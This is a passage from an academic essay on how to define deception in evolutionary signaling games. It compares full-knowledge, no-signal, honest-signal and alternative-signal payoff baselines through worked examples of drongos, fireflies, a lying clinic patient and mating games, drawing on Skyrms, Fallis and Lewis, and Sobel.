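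By Skyrms's test, however, the lying patient doesn't benefit. If the clinic had known about his infection, it would have given him an antibiotic, which is worth 10 to him, and he got only 5. The clinic lost, since it got 0 instead of 10, but the benefit clause isn't met, so the lie doesn't count as deception. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the test is too narrow as well as too broad, and so unsafe to use for general claims about deception.

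Comparing the patient's payoff with what he would get from a fully informed clinic is a mistake, because neither button would have fully informed it. A third button wouldn't have helped at first, since the clinic wouldn't have known what it meant and would have sent him home. He could only choose between payoffs of 5 and 2. If the benefit clause is meant to explain why a misleading signal keeps being sent, the relevant comparison is between those two payoffs.

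A defender of Skyrms could answer that this is only an information bottleneck. The patient would gladly tell the truth if he had a button for it, just as the monkey sentinel would distinguish leopards from eagles if it could. But the sentinel's ambiguous alarm is the most helpful signal it has, whereas the patient avoids a more helpful button. The honest button would leave the clinic with 2, and the lie leaves it with 0. The stakes are the same for both only in that the antibiotic is best. The patient and the clinic rank the other two treatments in opposite ways, and the full-knowledge baseline doesn't account for this disagreement, which the patient exploits by lying.

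The baseline also makes the verdict depend on an option that nobody uses, and it is hard to see why it should. The clinic in this example never gives anyone an antibiotic. Suppose it has none in stock. The same patients still tell the same lie with the same results. But a fully informed clinic would now have to send a patient with an infection home, and he would get only 2. His actual payoff of 5 is therefore a gain over the baseline, the clinic's 0 is still a loss, and the lie now counts as deception.

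Skyrms's test also errs in the other direction. Fallis and Lewis mention a misleading signal that passes the test on a particular occasion, even though the sender's strategy earns her 5.8 on average and she would earn 6 by always telling the whole truth.

### What the baseline is good for

Even its critics agree that the test is easy to apply. You need to know the true state, what the receiver did, what would have been best for him, and what each of these acts was worth to both players. You can apply it without knowing how probable the states were, which other signals the sender had, or what the receiver would have done if she had kept quiet. A biologist watching drongos, for example, would compare a meerkat that runs when there is no predator with one that stays and eats. Fallis and Lewis compare relying on the test to the drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is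 better there. That seems a little harsh, since they admit they have no necessary and sufficient conditions for sender benefit to offer in its place.

A sender that gains relative to this baseline is better off if the receiver doesn't find out what the state is. The gain is therefore also a reliable sign of a conflict of interest and a motive for concealment, which are often why people suspect deception. The drongo needs the meerkat not to know that the sky is empty, because a meerkat that knew would keep its food. The patient, however, would be delighted if the clinic found out about his infection, and lies only because of the buttons available to him.

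The lack of a gain is much weaker evidence against a conflict, since it shows only that the sender would have done at least as well if the receiver had known the truth.

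## Comparing payoffs with no signal

We can also judge a signal by what the receiver would have done without it. He would then have had only the prior probabilities to go on, and his best choice would have been the act with the highest expected payoff on those. Call this act a₀. On the *no-signal baseline*, if the true state is s and the signal leads the receiver to choose a:

- the sender gains if Sender(a, s) > Sender(a₀, s)
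- the receiver loses if Receiver(a, s) < Receiver(a₀, s)

The only change from the full-knowledge formula is that a₀ replaces a*, the best act in s. Since a₀ can't be better than a*, a receiver who loses compared with no signal also loses compared with full knowledge. The reverse doesn't hold, and a receiver can also gain compared with no signal.

In the mating game, a male who gets no signal does best to take every female to the water, for an average payoff of 6.7, against 5.3 for the beach and 3.3 for dry land. The table compares his payoffs with those in the first equilibrium, where terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal and he takes both to the beach.

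| Female | Male's payoff with the signal | With no signal | With full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Amphibious | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Aquatic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 8.7 | 6.7 | 10 |

When the female is amphibious, the shared signal lowers the male's payoff by 2, because without a signal he would have gone to the water, which was the right choice. When she is terrestrial, the signal raises his payoff by 8, although he still gets 2 less than he would if he knew her type. The shared signal therefore raises his payoff by 3 on average when he receives it. Over all three types, the average gain is 2, because the aquatic females' signal doesn't change what he does.

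If we use this baseline in Skyrms's definition, the terrestrial female no longer deceives the male, because both do better than they would have without the signal. The amphibious female still deceives him, since she gains 8 and he loses 2. But both females send the same signal, and the male learns the same thing from it and responds in the same way. The two cases differ only in whether he would have guessed right without the signal. Changing the baseline also doesn't fix the basic problem, which is that Skyrms counts a true but incomplete message as misinformation.

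The no-signal baseline better handles the case of the patient who has an infection and presses "migraine". Without buttons, the clinic would send everyone home, because its average payoff would be 4.7, compared with 3.3 for either treatment. This patient and the clinic would then each get 2. When he lies, he gets 5 and the clinic gets 0, so he gains 3 and the clinic loses 2. The lie now correctly counts as deception, whether or not the clinic has any antibiotic in stock.

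The two baselines also give different results for a second mating game that Fallis and Lewis describe, with only terrestrial and amphibious females, in equal numbers. An amphibious female sometimes sends a signal that terrestrial females send twice as often. The male takes her to dry land, where she gets 4 and he gets 0. If he had known her type, she would have got 0, so she gains 4 on Skyrms's test. But with no signal he would have gone to the beach, where she would have got 12. She therefore gets 8 less by misleading him than she would have got with no signal, which fits Fallis and Lewis's suspicion that a signal like this might be an accident.

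### Why listening pays on average

It is no coincidence that the male gains on average. We can write the value of a signal m to the receiver as

V(m) = Σ P(s | m) × [Receiver(a, s) − Receiver(a₀, s)]

where the sum runs over the states and P(s | m) is the probability of s given the signal. If the receiver responds best to m, no act has a higher expected payoff on these probabilities than a. Since a₀ is one of the acts he could have chosen, V(m) can't be negative. In plain terms, he could always have ignored the signal. This is true of each signal, so it is also true of the average over all of them.

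A true alarm raises the meerkat's payoff by 10, because without it the meerkat would have stayed and got nothing, and a false alarm lowers its payoff by 4. Half of the calls are true, so a call raises the payoff by 3 on average. The drongo calls two-fifths of the time, so its calls raise the meerkat's average payoff by 1.2, from 8 to 9.2.

A receiver who responds best to the true frequencies can therefore lose in particular states but not on average. If deception required an average loss compared with no signal, the drongo would not be a deceiver, and neither would any other cheat whose victims had adjusted to it. A harm clause that compares payoffs with no signal therefore has to apply state by state.

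Receivers come to ignore a signal that is false too often, but some deception can last. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* describes a model in which honest signaling and occasional deception can persist together, depending on how much punishment there is.

The argument takes the sender's strategy as given, which limits where it applies. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) point out in *Value of information in noncooperative games* that additional information hurts a player in some games. Their example is a game where moving first is an advantage and the second player can see the first player's move. Suppose two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. If the second can see the first driving onto it, he has to wait, and the first driver, knowing this, drives on. The second might do better if he couldn't see and the first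 knew it. Ignoring what he sees doesn't help him once the other car is on the bridge.

### Receivers who misjudge a signal

A receiver can lose on average if it treats a signal as more reliable than it is. Let q be the proportion of occasions without a hawk on which the drongo calls. A meerkat that flees at every call then gets an average payoff of 10 − 3.2q, which is less than the 8 it would get by ignoring the calls once q passes 5/8. The rogue drongo that calls on every occasion leaves a trusting meerkat with an average of 6.8, which is 1.2 less than if it ignored the calls.

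However, a signal can still benefit receivers who misjudge it. A male firefly who trusts the first predator to copy the mating flash may be eaten, but nearly all flashes still come from mates, so males who trust them do better than males who don't. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for mating, −30 for being eaten and 0 for flying on. If mates are present a third of the time and predators a sixth, as in *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, males who keep trusting every flash gain on average until two-thirds of the predators copy it, after which they lose on average.

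Lachmann and Bergstrom (2004), in *The disadvantage of combinatorial communication*, use the value of information to distinguish several types of deception. Cosma Shalizi summarizes their argument in a blog post, *Every word she says is a lie, including 'and' and 'the'* (2005). The average value over all signals can be negative away from equilibrium, but not at equilibrium. In a combinatorial language, where speakers build messages out of parts, the value of a particular message can be negative even at equilibrium.

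This seems to contradict the result that each signal has a value of at least zero. But listeners don't hear most phrases often enough to learn how speakers use them, so they work out a phrase's meaning from its words. Suppose a guide calls hundreds of plants "safe", and a listener hears about each plant only once. For nine plants in ten the guide tells the truth, and eating the plant is worth 10. He always lies about the rest, and eating one of those is worth −50. A listener who believes "safe" averages 4, and one who ignores it gets 0, so believing it is the better policy. But "safe" followed by the name of one of the poisonous plants has a value of −50. The listener could protect himself by learning that this phrase is always false, but he hears it only once.

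Lachmann and Bergstrom suggest that this extra scope for deception may be one reason few, if any, other species combine signals as people do. Shalizi notes that we would still need to know why the benefits outweighed this drawback for humans.

Negative value is a poor general test for deception, though. The drongo's call is worth 3 to a meerkat that chooses its best response, because half the calls are true. A test that counted only messages with negative value as deceptive would miss the drongo's false alarms, unless the drongo gave so many that meerkats ought to stop listening.

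### Baseline payoffs and what a signal means

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, use payoffs without signaling for another purpose, to work out what a signal means. They don't make the comparison state by state. Each player's baseline is the average payoff over all the states if the receiver always does a₀:

- receiver's baseline = Σ P(s) × Receiver(a₀, s)
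- sender's baseline = Σ P(s) × Sender(a₀, s)

Shea and colleagues then take a signal that senders use at equilibrium and that receivers respond to differently than to at least one other signal. Its *functional content* consists of the states in which senders send it and both players get more than their baselines. They weight each state by multiplying the smaller of the two players' gains by the probability of the state given the signal, then scale the weights so that they add up to one.

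In the first mating game, the baselines are 6.7 for the male and 4 for the female. After the shared signal, he gets 8 and she gets 10, whichever of the two types she is. Both types send the signal, so it means "terrestrial or amphibious", with equal weight on each, and it is always true. Shea and colleagues stress that the male's payoffs are always above his baseline. But that baseline is his average payoff without signals, and with an amphibious female, 8 is less than the 10 he would have got from her.

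Their example of deception is a game in which males display to females. Mating gives the male a payoff of 2, and gives the female 2 if he is of high quality and 0 if he is not. If she refuses, both get 1. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by 1/4 and a low-quality male's by 1/2. At the equilibrium they discuss, all high-quality males display, and enough low-quality males do so that half of all displays come from high-quality males. Females accept half of the males that display and refuse all other males.

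Without displays, a female would do best to refuse every male, so each player's baseline payoff is 1. Both players get more than this on average from a display only when the male is of high quality, so a display means that he is. When a low-quality male displays, the message is false. If the female accepts him, he gets 1.5 after the loss from displaying and she gets 0, which is deception under the definition. If she refuses him, he has only attempted deception.

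A receiver may gain nothing from a signal, as the females in this example show. After a display, a female has an expected payoff of 1 whether she accepts or refuses. After no display, she refuses and gets 1. Her average payoff is therefore 1, the same as it would be without any displays.

Averaging the baseline over the states can make a signal count as false even when it benefits both players. In another example from Shea and colleagues, sender and receiver have the same payoffs, and there are three equally likely states but only two signals. Without a signal, the receiver's best act has an average payoff of 4. The sender uses one signal for the first two states, and the receiver's response yields 7 in the first and 4 in the second. Since 4 does not exceed the baseline, the signal means only the first state, and it should count as false whenever the sender uses it in the second. But the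 act the receiver would have chosen without a signal yields 0 in the second state, so the false signal gains both players 4. Shea and colleagues say that none of their examples before the male display involves false content, but by their own procedure this one does. Birch points out that their account of content allows false signals that benefit the receiver.

Adding 1 to every payoff in the second state gives nobody a reason to act differently, but it raises the baseline to 4.3 and the payoff from the signal in that state to 5. The signal now means "first or second state" and is always true. An average baseline may be reasonable for asking which states keep a signaling practice going. It is less suitable for measuring what a signal did to a receiver on one occasion, because the comparison also reflects how good or bad the state already was.

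Shea and colleagues discuss a further problem that arises when signals are costly. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, an animal signals its need to a relative that can give it food. As they report, Bergstrom and Lachmann showed in 1997 that this game has equilibria in which the signals reveal the animal's need but both players do worse than they would with uninformative signals. In these equilibria, no state gives both players more than their baseline payoffs, so the signals have no functional content even though they are perfectly informative. Shea and colleagues suggest that a more local baseline might help but leave the question open.

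The receiver in that game can't avoid the loss from signaling by ignoring the signals. The two animals are related, so whatever the signaler loses by signaling also lowers the receiver's payoff. The proof that listening benefits the receiver assumes that his payoff depends only on the state and on what he does, which isn't true here.

### When silence is informative

In the display game, a male who doesn't display reveals that he is certainly of low quality. His not displaying is more informative than a display, though Shea and colleagues say it is natural to regard it as the absence of a signal. A drongo's silence is informative in the same way, since it means there is no hawk. So a receiver acting on the prior probabilities may act differently than he would if this sender had stayed silent.

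Suppose that a hawk is nearby half the time. Fleeing then has an expected payoff of 8 and staying only 5, so without signals the meerkat would always flee. The drongo still calls whenever there is a hawk and a quarter of the time when there isn't. When it gives a false alarm, the meerkat flees and gets 6, and the drongo gets 5. Compared with the no-signal baseline, neither has gained or lost anything, because the meerkat would have fled anyway. But if the drongo had kept quiet, the meerkat would have stayed and eaten its food. Compared with that outcome, the drongo has gained 5 and the meerkat has lost 4, just as they do where hawks are rare. It would be odd if the same false alarm stopped being deceptive because hawks were more common.

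We could instead compare the signal with what would happen if this sender stayed silent, but that depends on how the receiver would interpret the silence. In the mating game every female sends a signal, so the male has no experience of silence. He might rely on the prior probabilities and go to the water, or he might suspect that a silent female had something to hide.

People often fail to suspect this. Big Think reported an experiment in which senders could reveal a number or withhold it, and receivers then had to guess it. Receivers should have taken silence to mean the lowest number, because senders with a higher one had a reason to reveal it. Instead they guessed too high, as the senders had expected, and the researchers called them "insufficiently skeptical of nondisclosure". Repeated feedback reduced the mistake, though the researchers thought the rules had confused some receivers.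 If silence can leave a receiver with the wrong idea, it isn't a neutral baseline for measuring the effects of other signals.

It also matters whether "no signal" means that one sender keeps quiet or that nobody signals. Suppose again that a hawk is nearby one time in five, and that other animals would warn the meerkat of four hawks in five and never give false alarms. When the drongo calls as before, the meerkat is warned of every hawk but also runs from the false alarms, and averages 9.2. It would average 9.6 if only the drongo kept quiet, and 8 if no animal gave alarms.

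The meerkat would do best to ignore the drongo and listen to the others, but drongos mimic other species' alarms, so it may not be able to tell their calls from the rest. If it can't, fleeing at every alarm is still its best response. It then gains 1.2 on average from alarm calls as a whole, as the value-of-information result leads us to expect, but loses 0.4 on average from the drongo's calls. So a receiver can respond to its signals in the best way available and still lose on average from one sender's signals.

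## Comparing payoffs with an honest signal or the sender's other options

If the benefit clause is to explain why a sender misleads, it should compare the misleading signal with something else she could have done. The obvious alternative is to tell the truth. On the *honest-signal baseline*, we suppose that the sender sends the honest signal for the true state s and that the receiver responds to it as he normally does, with an act aₕ. Then:

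- the sender gains if Sender(a, s) > Sender(aₕ, s)
- the receiver loses if Receiver(a, s) < Receiver(aₕ, s)

When there is no hawk, the drongo's honest option is to stay silent, and the meerkat then stays and eats. Compared with silence, the drongo gains 5 from the false alarm and the meerkat loses 4, the same as on the full-knowledge baseline. The honest option for the patient with an infection is to press "no migraine", which would get him sent home. He would also be sent home if there were no buttons, so his lie counts as deception here, as it does on the no-signal baseline.

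Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, describe a model in which it is clear which signal is honest. They based it on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes give false alarm calls near food. The calls make nearby dominant monkeys flee about 40 percent of the time, and the caller can then take their bananas.

In the first stage of the model, a sender and a receiver learn to signal from scratch. Each keeps an urn for every situation it can face, draws a ball to decide what to do, and adds another ball of the same kind if the result is good. They nearly always end up with one signal for "predator" and one for "no predator". In the second stage, the sender can send the "predator" signal instead of its usual one. In a quarter of the rounds, the sender can lie safely. If the receiver flees in one of these rounds, the sender adds two balls for what it did. If the receiver stays,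 the sender adds none and the receiver adds one.

The sender gets two balls from a successful lie and none from the honest signal, which is the one it learned to use in the first stage. After a million rounds of each stage, the sender succeeded at lying about 90 percent of the time when it had a safe chance. When safe chances were much more common than one round in four, the attempted lies eventually made the signals meaningless.

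### Finding the honest signal

Most signaling games have no first stage in which the players learn honest meanings. Fallis and Lewis stress that a signal means nothing by itself and that the information it carries depends on the sender's whole strategy. A signal that misleads the receiver under one strategy gives him no information under another in which the sender uses it in every state. If all the females in the mating game sent the same signal, an amphibious female would have no honest signal to send. Inventing one wouldn't help her, because the males wouldn't know what it meant.

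When people communicate in a language, the accepted meanings of words could determine which signals are honest. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019) takes this approach in an economic model, where a message is a lie if its accepted meaning excludes the true state. A message can also be true without being the whole truth. But Sobel points out that players in a game with costless messages could swap words without changing anyone's payoffs, so any informative equilibrium has a version in which every sender lies. For example, letters of recommendation may overstate a candidate's abilities without deceiving anyone, if readers discount the praise correctly.

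A literally honest letter is a poor baseline when referees usually inflate their praise. Suppose they call good students "outstanding" and average students "good". A referee who honestly calls a good student "good" will make readers think the student is average. The usual inflated letter helps readers compared with this one.

Skyrms and Barrett propose taking a signal's meaning from situations where the sender and receiver have common interest. A drongo's alarm means that there is a predator, because that is how drongos use it when both animals want the meerkat to run. The alarms that drongos give to steal food don't affect the meaning, and wouldn't even if they became the majority. If those alarms did count, the call would mean something like "there is a predator or the drongo wants the meerkat's food", and it could never be false.

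In 2014 Birch suggested a different rule, which takes a signal's meaning from the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal. Skyrms and Barrett object with a game of three states and three signals, in which the sender uses the first signal for the first two states and divides the third state between the other two signals. The nearest such equilibrium can assign the second signal to the second state, although the sender never uses it in that state and often uses it in the third. Their own rule assigns it to the third state. They admit that the conditions for applying their rule may not hold, in which case it assigns no meaning.

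### The sender's other options

We can avoid the question of honesty by comparing the misleading signal with all the other signals the sender might have sent. One possible baseline is the highest payoff she could have gotten from any of them. If her payoff from the misleading signal exceeds this baseline, a sender who maximizes her payoff would choose it.

Evolution and simple learning don't always find the best option, but they do favor options that are better than average. Biologists and game theorists often model this with the *replicator dynamics*, which Skyrms standardly uses. Let P(m | s) be how often senders use signal m in state s, and let aₘ be the act with which receivers respond. The average payoff in that state is

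Average(s) = Σ P(m | s) × Sender(aₘ, s)

and the frequency of each signal changes at the rate

P(m | s) × [Sender(aₘ, s) − Average(s)]

So a signal becomes more common in a state if its payoff is above the average for that state, and less common if its payoff is below it. Fallis and Lewis also explain this with urns. Each state has an urn of colored balls, one color for each signal, and a draw determines which signal the sender uses. Before the next round, someone adds or removes balls of that color, depending on the payoff.

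A third possibility is to compare whole strategies instead of single signals. We average the sender's payoff over all states and the signals she sends in them, assuming that the receiver makes the best response to each strategy. This fits the idea that signals have no meaning outside a strategy, but we still need a way to choose which other strategy to compare against.

### One signal, five comparisons

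These baselines disagree about the second mating game, the one without aquatic females. The female's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females use three signals, M1, M2 and M3, and the male makes his best response to each.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often terrestrial females send it | 3/4 | never | 1/4 |
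| How often amphibious females send it | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Probability that the sender is amphibious | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Where the male goes | Dry land | Water | Beach |
| Payoffs if she is amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

When an amphibious female sends M1, she misleads the male, because the signal lowers the probability that she is amphibious from 1/2 to 1/3. M2 is the honest signal for her, since only amphibious females send it. Fallis and Lewis say at one point that no available signal would completely reveal her type, but this must be a slip. M3 gives the male no information, so he goes to the beach, as he would without a signal.

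M1 gives her 4 and the male 0, which we can compare with each of the baselines.

| Baseline | Her payoff | His payoff | Her result from M1 | His result from M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | 0 | 10 | Gains 4 | Loses 10 |
| Honest signal, M2 | 0 | 10 | Gains 4 | Loses 10 |
| No signal | 12 | 6 | Loses 8 | Loses 6 |
| Best other signal, M3 | 12 | 6 | Loses 8 | Loses 6 |
| Average over her signals | 4.5 | 5.25 | Loses 0.5 | Loses 5.25 |

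The male loses whichever baseline we use, so M1 meets the harm clause. Whether it meets the benefit clause depends on the baseline. The female does better by sending M1 than by telling the truth, but she would have done much better still by sending M3, which wouldn't have misled him.

Comparing whole strategies doesn't settle whether M1 is deceptive either. Her three-signal strategy earns an average of 8.3 over both types of female, whereas always revealing the type would earn 6 and always sending the same signal would earn 12. Fallis and Lewis therefore say that the answer depends on which strategy females used before. M1 could be deceptive if they used to reveal their type, because they then had a reason to adopt the three-signal strategy. If they always sent the same signal, they had no such reason, and amphibious females' use of M1 may be just an accident.

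The males average a payoff of 7.1 under the three-signal strategy, more than the 6 they would get if the females revealed nothing. So a signal that harms the male each time it is sent can be part of a strategy that benefits him compared with getting no information. Martínez similarly objects to judging signals one at a time.

Using whole strategies to explain what any one female does is a problem because males change their response when all the females change strategy, but not when only one does. If females always revealed their type, an amphibious female would get 4 instead of 0 by pretending to be terrestrial, so she would have a reason to do it. If females had always sent the same signal, an amphibious female would get 12 whichever signal she sent, so a new signal might spread by chance.

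Fallis and Lewis conclude that an accident can count as deception under Skyrms's test. Nothing in the test rules out that M1 is an accident, though they don't claim it must be one. M1 isn't part of an equilibrium, since an amphibious female would do better by sending M3 more often. Nor would the replicator dynamics make M1 more common, because its payoff is 4 and the average is 4.5.

This last argument holds only near the frequencies they chose, as they acknowledge. M3 is worth 12 to an amphibious female because the male can't tell which type sent it. If amphibious females sent M3 more than 3/8 of the time while terrestrial females still sent it 1/4 of the time, it would become a sign that the female was amphibious. The male's best response would then be to go to the water, and M3 would be worth 0 to her. If males still responded to M1 by going to dry land, M1 would then be her best signal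 and selection would favor it.

M1 can also be above average without being best. Suppose that terrestrial females send M1 on 7/8 of occasions and M3 on 1/8, while amphibious females send M1 on 3/8, M2 on 1/2 and M3 on 1/8. The male responds to each signal as before. M2, which is worth 0 to an amphibious female, has become more common, so her average payoff falls to 3. M1 is still worth 4, so it now spreads, even though M3 is still worth 12. The lie is now beneficial by the replicator criterion, although its payoff has not changed, because amphibious females tell the truth more often.

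Comparing whole strategies can also give the wrong answer because a loss in one state can hide the benefit of a misleading signal in another. In the variant where the sender averages 5.8 instead of the 6 she would get from full disclosure, terrestrial females send M1 on 4/5 of occasions and M2 on the rest, and amphibious females send each half the time. An amphibious female who sends the misleading signal, M1, earns 4 instead of 0. The strategy averages less than full disclosure only because terrestrial females sometimes send M2, which takes the male to the water and lowers their payoff by 12. If they always sent M1, the strategy would average 7.

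Fallis and Lewis have no general criterion to replace Skyrms's, because a sender can benefit in several ways that don't always coincide. They think we can still recognize clear cases, such as when the signal is part of an equilibrium or when selection makes it more common.

### Misleading signals at equilibrium

The replicator criterion, the first of these ways, can conflict with the comparisons between signals. At equilibrium, all the signals that a sender uses in a given state must give her the same payoff, or she would do better by using only the best of them. No signal she uses can therefore exceed the average payoff for that state. The criterion can explain why a misleading signal is spreading, but at equilibrium no signal in use can count as beneficial under it.

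Fallis and Lewis's example of deception at equilibrium comes from the first mating game, where there are also aquatic females. Terrestrial females now say "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" 2/9 of the time. Amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have their own signal. The male still plays safe and goes to the beach whether he hears "terrestrial" or "amphibious". An amphibious female who says "terrestrial" misleads him and gets 10, her highest possible payoff, but she would also have got 10 by saying "amphibious".

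The next table shows how much the sender gains or loses on each baseline in this case and three earlier ones.

| Misleading signal | Full knowledge | Honest signal | No signal | Best other signal | Average in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drongo's false alarm | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 | +3.75 |
| Patient's false "migraine" | −5 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +2.1 |
| Amphibious female's M1, second mating game | +4 | +4 | −8 | −8 | −0.5 |
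| Amphibious female's "terrestrial", first mating game | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

Fallis and Lewis count the last signal as deceptive because it belongs to an equilibrium strategy that no other strategy can beat. The strategy's average payoff is 10, compared with 4.7 for revealing everything. They consider the objection that the system may have reached this equilibrium by accident, since nobody is misled at some others. They answer that a great many equilibria of this game involve misleading signals. The male goes to the beach whenever both types send each of the two signals between 1/5 and 4/5 of the time. An amphibious female's "terrestrial" signal misleads him whenever terrestrial females send it more than twice as often as amphibious ones.

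Their answer shows that misleading signals could easily arise in this game, but not that misleading the male benefits anyone. The females benefit because he doesn't know which of the two types he has met. Both types could keep him ignorant by sending the same signal, which would also earn them 10 without misleading anyone. Selection would therefore neither favor nor eliminate the misleading signal. By the standard that Fallis and Lewis apply to Skyrms, this signal might also be an accident.

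The false displays in Shea and colleagues' example raise the same difficulty. A low-quality male who displays gets 1.5 if the female accepts him and 0.5 if she refuses. He gains when a display succeeds, but his average payoff from displaying is 1, the same as from not displaying. A test that required a misleading signal to have a higher payoff than the sender's other options would exclude much of the deception that persists at equilibrium. If the test also allowed equal payoffs, it would include the misleading signals in the first mating game.

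### Sobel's damage

Sobel measures the receiver's loss against the sender's other options. He calls a message *damaging* in a given state if some other message would have led the receiver to choose an act that was better for him in that state. In the notation used here, m is damaging in s if there is a message n such that

Receiver(aₘ, s) < Receiver(aₙ, s)

This definition of damage compares the receiver's payoff with what he would have got from the message that was best for him, whether or not that message was honest or in the sender's interest. A receiver who never reacts to messages can't suffer damage in this sense, however badly he does, because no other message would have changed what he did.

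Sobel defines deception separately, without mentioning payoffs. A message is deceptive if another available message would have given the receiver beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the odds of the true state must be no better against any other state than they would have been after the other message, and worse against at least one. By this definition, M3 is deceptive when an amphibious female sends it, because M2 would have revealed her type. This holds even though M3 leaves the male's probabilities unchanged. M3 is also damaging, because he gets 6 on the beach instead of 10 in the water. Sobel accepts that partial disclosure is deceptive when full disclosure was possible, which Fallis and Lewis would call keeping someone in the dark.

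Sobel considers using the receiver's prior beliefs, and the action the receiver would choose based on them, as the benchmark. He rejects this because a message could then count as deceptive even if it had no influence on the receiver's beliefs, and because a sender might be unable to avoid deceiving. For example, if a buyer becomes suspicious as soon as a seller says anything, every message leaves him with less accurate beliefs about a good car than he had before. An honest seller of a good car would then be deceiving him whatever she said. On Sobel's definition, she always has a message that isn't deceptive.

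A deceptive message need not be damaging. Suppose it is going to rain, and a forecaster can either give equal chances of rain and sun, or give rain and sun a 40 percent chance each and snow 20 percent. The second forecast is deceptive in Sobel's sense, because it makes snow seem more likely and rain less likely than the first does. A coat is worth 10 to you in rain or snow and nothing in the sun, while light clothes are worth 12 in the sun and nothing otherwise. After the first forecast, you would wear light clothes, which are worth 6 on average, compared with 5 for the coat. After the second, you would wear the coat, which is worth 6 on average, compared with 4.8 for light clothes. Since it rains, you are better off with the deceptive forecast, which leaves you with 10 instead of 0.

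Sobel proves that if the receiver has exactly one good act for each state and gets nothing from any other act, a deceptive message never leaves the receiver better off than the more accurate message would have. The coat example doesn't meet this condition because the coat is good in both rain and snow.

For other payoffs, Sobel needs a stricter notion of deception. A message is *strongly deceptive* if the sender could have sent another that would have led the receiver to give the true state a higher probability and to reduce the probabilities of all the others by the same proportion. That other message would move the receiver's beliefs straight toward the truth. For example, a forecast of a 70 percent chance of rain, 20 percent of sun and 10 percent of snow would be halfway between the second forecast and the truth. The more accurate message can lead the receiver to change his act only if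 the new act is at least as good for him in the true state. Sobel shows that a strongly deceptive message is always damaging if no best response to it is also a best response to the more accurate message. Conversely, a message that would be damaging whatever the receiver's payoffs were must be strongly deceptive. With only two states, all deceptive messages are strongly deceptive, because beliefs can move only toward the truth or away from it.

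Damage can also occur without deception, as the first mating game shows. In the equilibrium where terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal, the male responds to an amphibious female's signal by going to the beach, where his payoff is 8. If she had sent the aquatic females' signal, he would have gone to the water and got 10. Her signal is therefore damaging, but it is not deceptive, because the other signal would have falsely convinced him that she was aquatic.

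If the sender and receiver always get the same payoff, no message is damaging at equilibrium, because the message that is best for the sender is also best for the receiver. For example, a monkey with only one alarm call for both leopards and eagles does no damage by using it, although the listener would have done better if it had known which predator was there.

### Bluffs

Sobel informally describes *bluffs* as deceptions that benefit the sender, but he formally defines a bluff as a deceptive *charade*. A charade is a message that the sender wouldn't choose if the receiver already knew the true state. In poker, a player with a weak hand makes a large bet because her opponent can't see her cards. If he could, he would call the bet and she would lose the money, so she wouldn't make it.

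The definition works for poker because betting is costly. If messages are costless, a fully informed receiver will ignore them, so the sender has no reason to prefer one to another and none of them can be a charade. Sobel proves this, so M1 in the second mating game isn't a bluff, and neither is the drongo's false alarm if calling is costless.

If calling reduced the drongo's payoff by 0.1, it would keep quiet in front of a fully informed meerkat, and its false alarm would become a bluff. But reducing the payoff from sending M1 by the same amount would also make M1 a bluff when an amphibious female sent it, even though she would get 3.9 from M1 and could have had 12 from M3. So a signal can be a bluff in Sobel's formal sense even when the sender would have done better by sending a different one.

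## Whether the sender must benefit

These comparisons matter only if a deceiver has to gain something in the first place. The usual argument that she does goes like this:

1. Deceiving someone is different from misleading him by mistake.
2. A deceptive signal and a mistaken one can affect the receiver in exactly the same way, so the difference must lie in why the sender sends them.
3. When people deceive, their intention explains why they send the signal. Fireflies have no such intentions, so something else must explain it.
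4. A benefit to the sender can explain it, because selection or learning makes a rewarding signal more common.
5. So where there is no intention to mislead, deception requires a benefit to the sender.

Fallis and Lewis defend roughly this argument. They admit that a definition should ideally say what something is without explaining why it happens. But they think deception is a special case, because a deceptive signal, unlike a merely misleading one, has some explanation for why the sender sends it.

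The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. According to step 4, a benefit to the sender can explain a misleading signal, but the conclusion follows only if nothing else can. The main objections to the sender-benefit clause are cases of misleading signals that exist for some other reason.

In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis gives a more mechanical version of the argument. He wants to distinguish signals that some process has optimized to make receivers predict wrongly from signals that happen to mislead once. Rewarding senders for misleading receivers is one such process. By "reward" he means only that a behavior becomes more common the more it benefits the sender, whether or not anybody enjoys anything. The first predatory firefly to copy a mating flash may do so by accident, but the meal helps it pass on the mutation, so its descendants will copy the flash too.

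If a reward is whatever makes a behavior more common, it necessarily explains why the behavior becomes common. But this definition does not require the reward to go to the sender.

### Mistakes, single and repeated

The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that a person can deceive someone by mistake. He once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing that they were. Mele argues that he deceived his son in a standard sense of the word, since "deceive" can mean to cause someone to believe what is false. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, replies that misperceiving and miscalculating also cause false beliefs but aren't deceiving. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "deceive", but Mele's remark still has a different explanation from a lie, and the benefit clause is an attempt to capture that difference.

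Repeated misinformation can be the result of error rather than deception. Suppose again that a nervous drongo mistakes every pigeon for a hawk, but that its neighbors always carry their food with them when they flee, so it never gets a meal from its false alarms. The drongo systematically misinforms them, but only because it is bad at recognizing hawks.

Harm to the receiver isn't enough to define deception either. Lachmann and Bergstrom proposed that a message is deceptive if its value to the receiver is negative. Artiga and Paternotte report McWhirter's objection that this would count a mistake as deception even if it hurt the sender as well. Artiga and Paternotte conclude that theories like Skyrms's need payoff clauses to distinguish deception from error at all.

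### Lies that cost the liar

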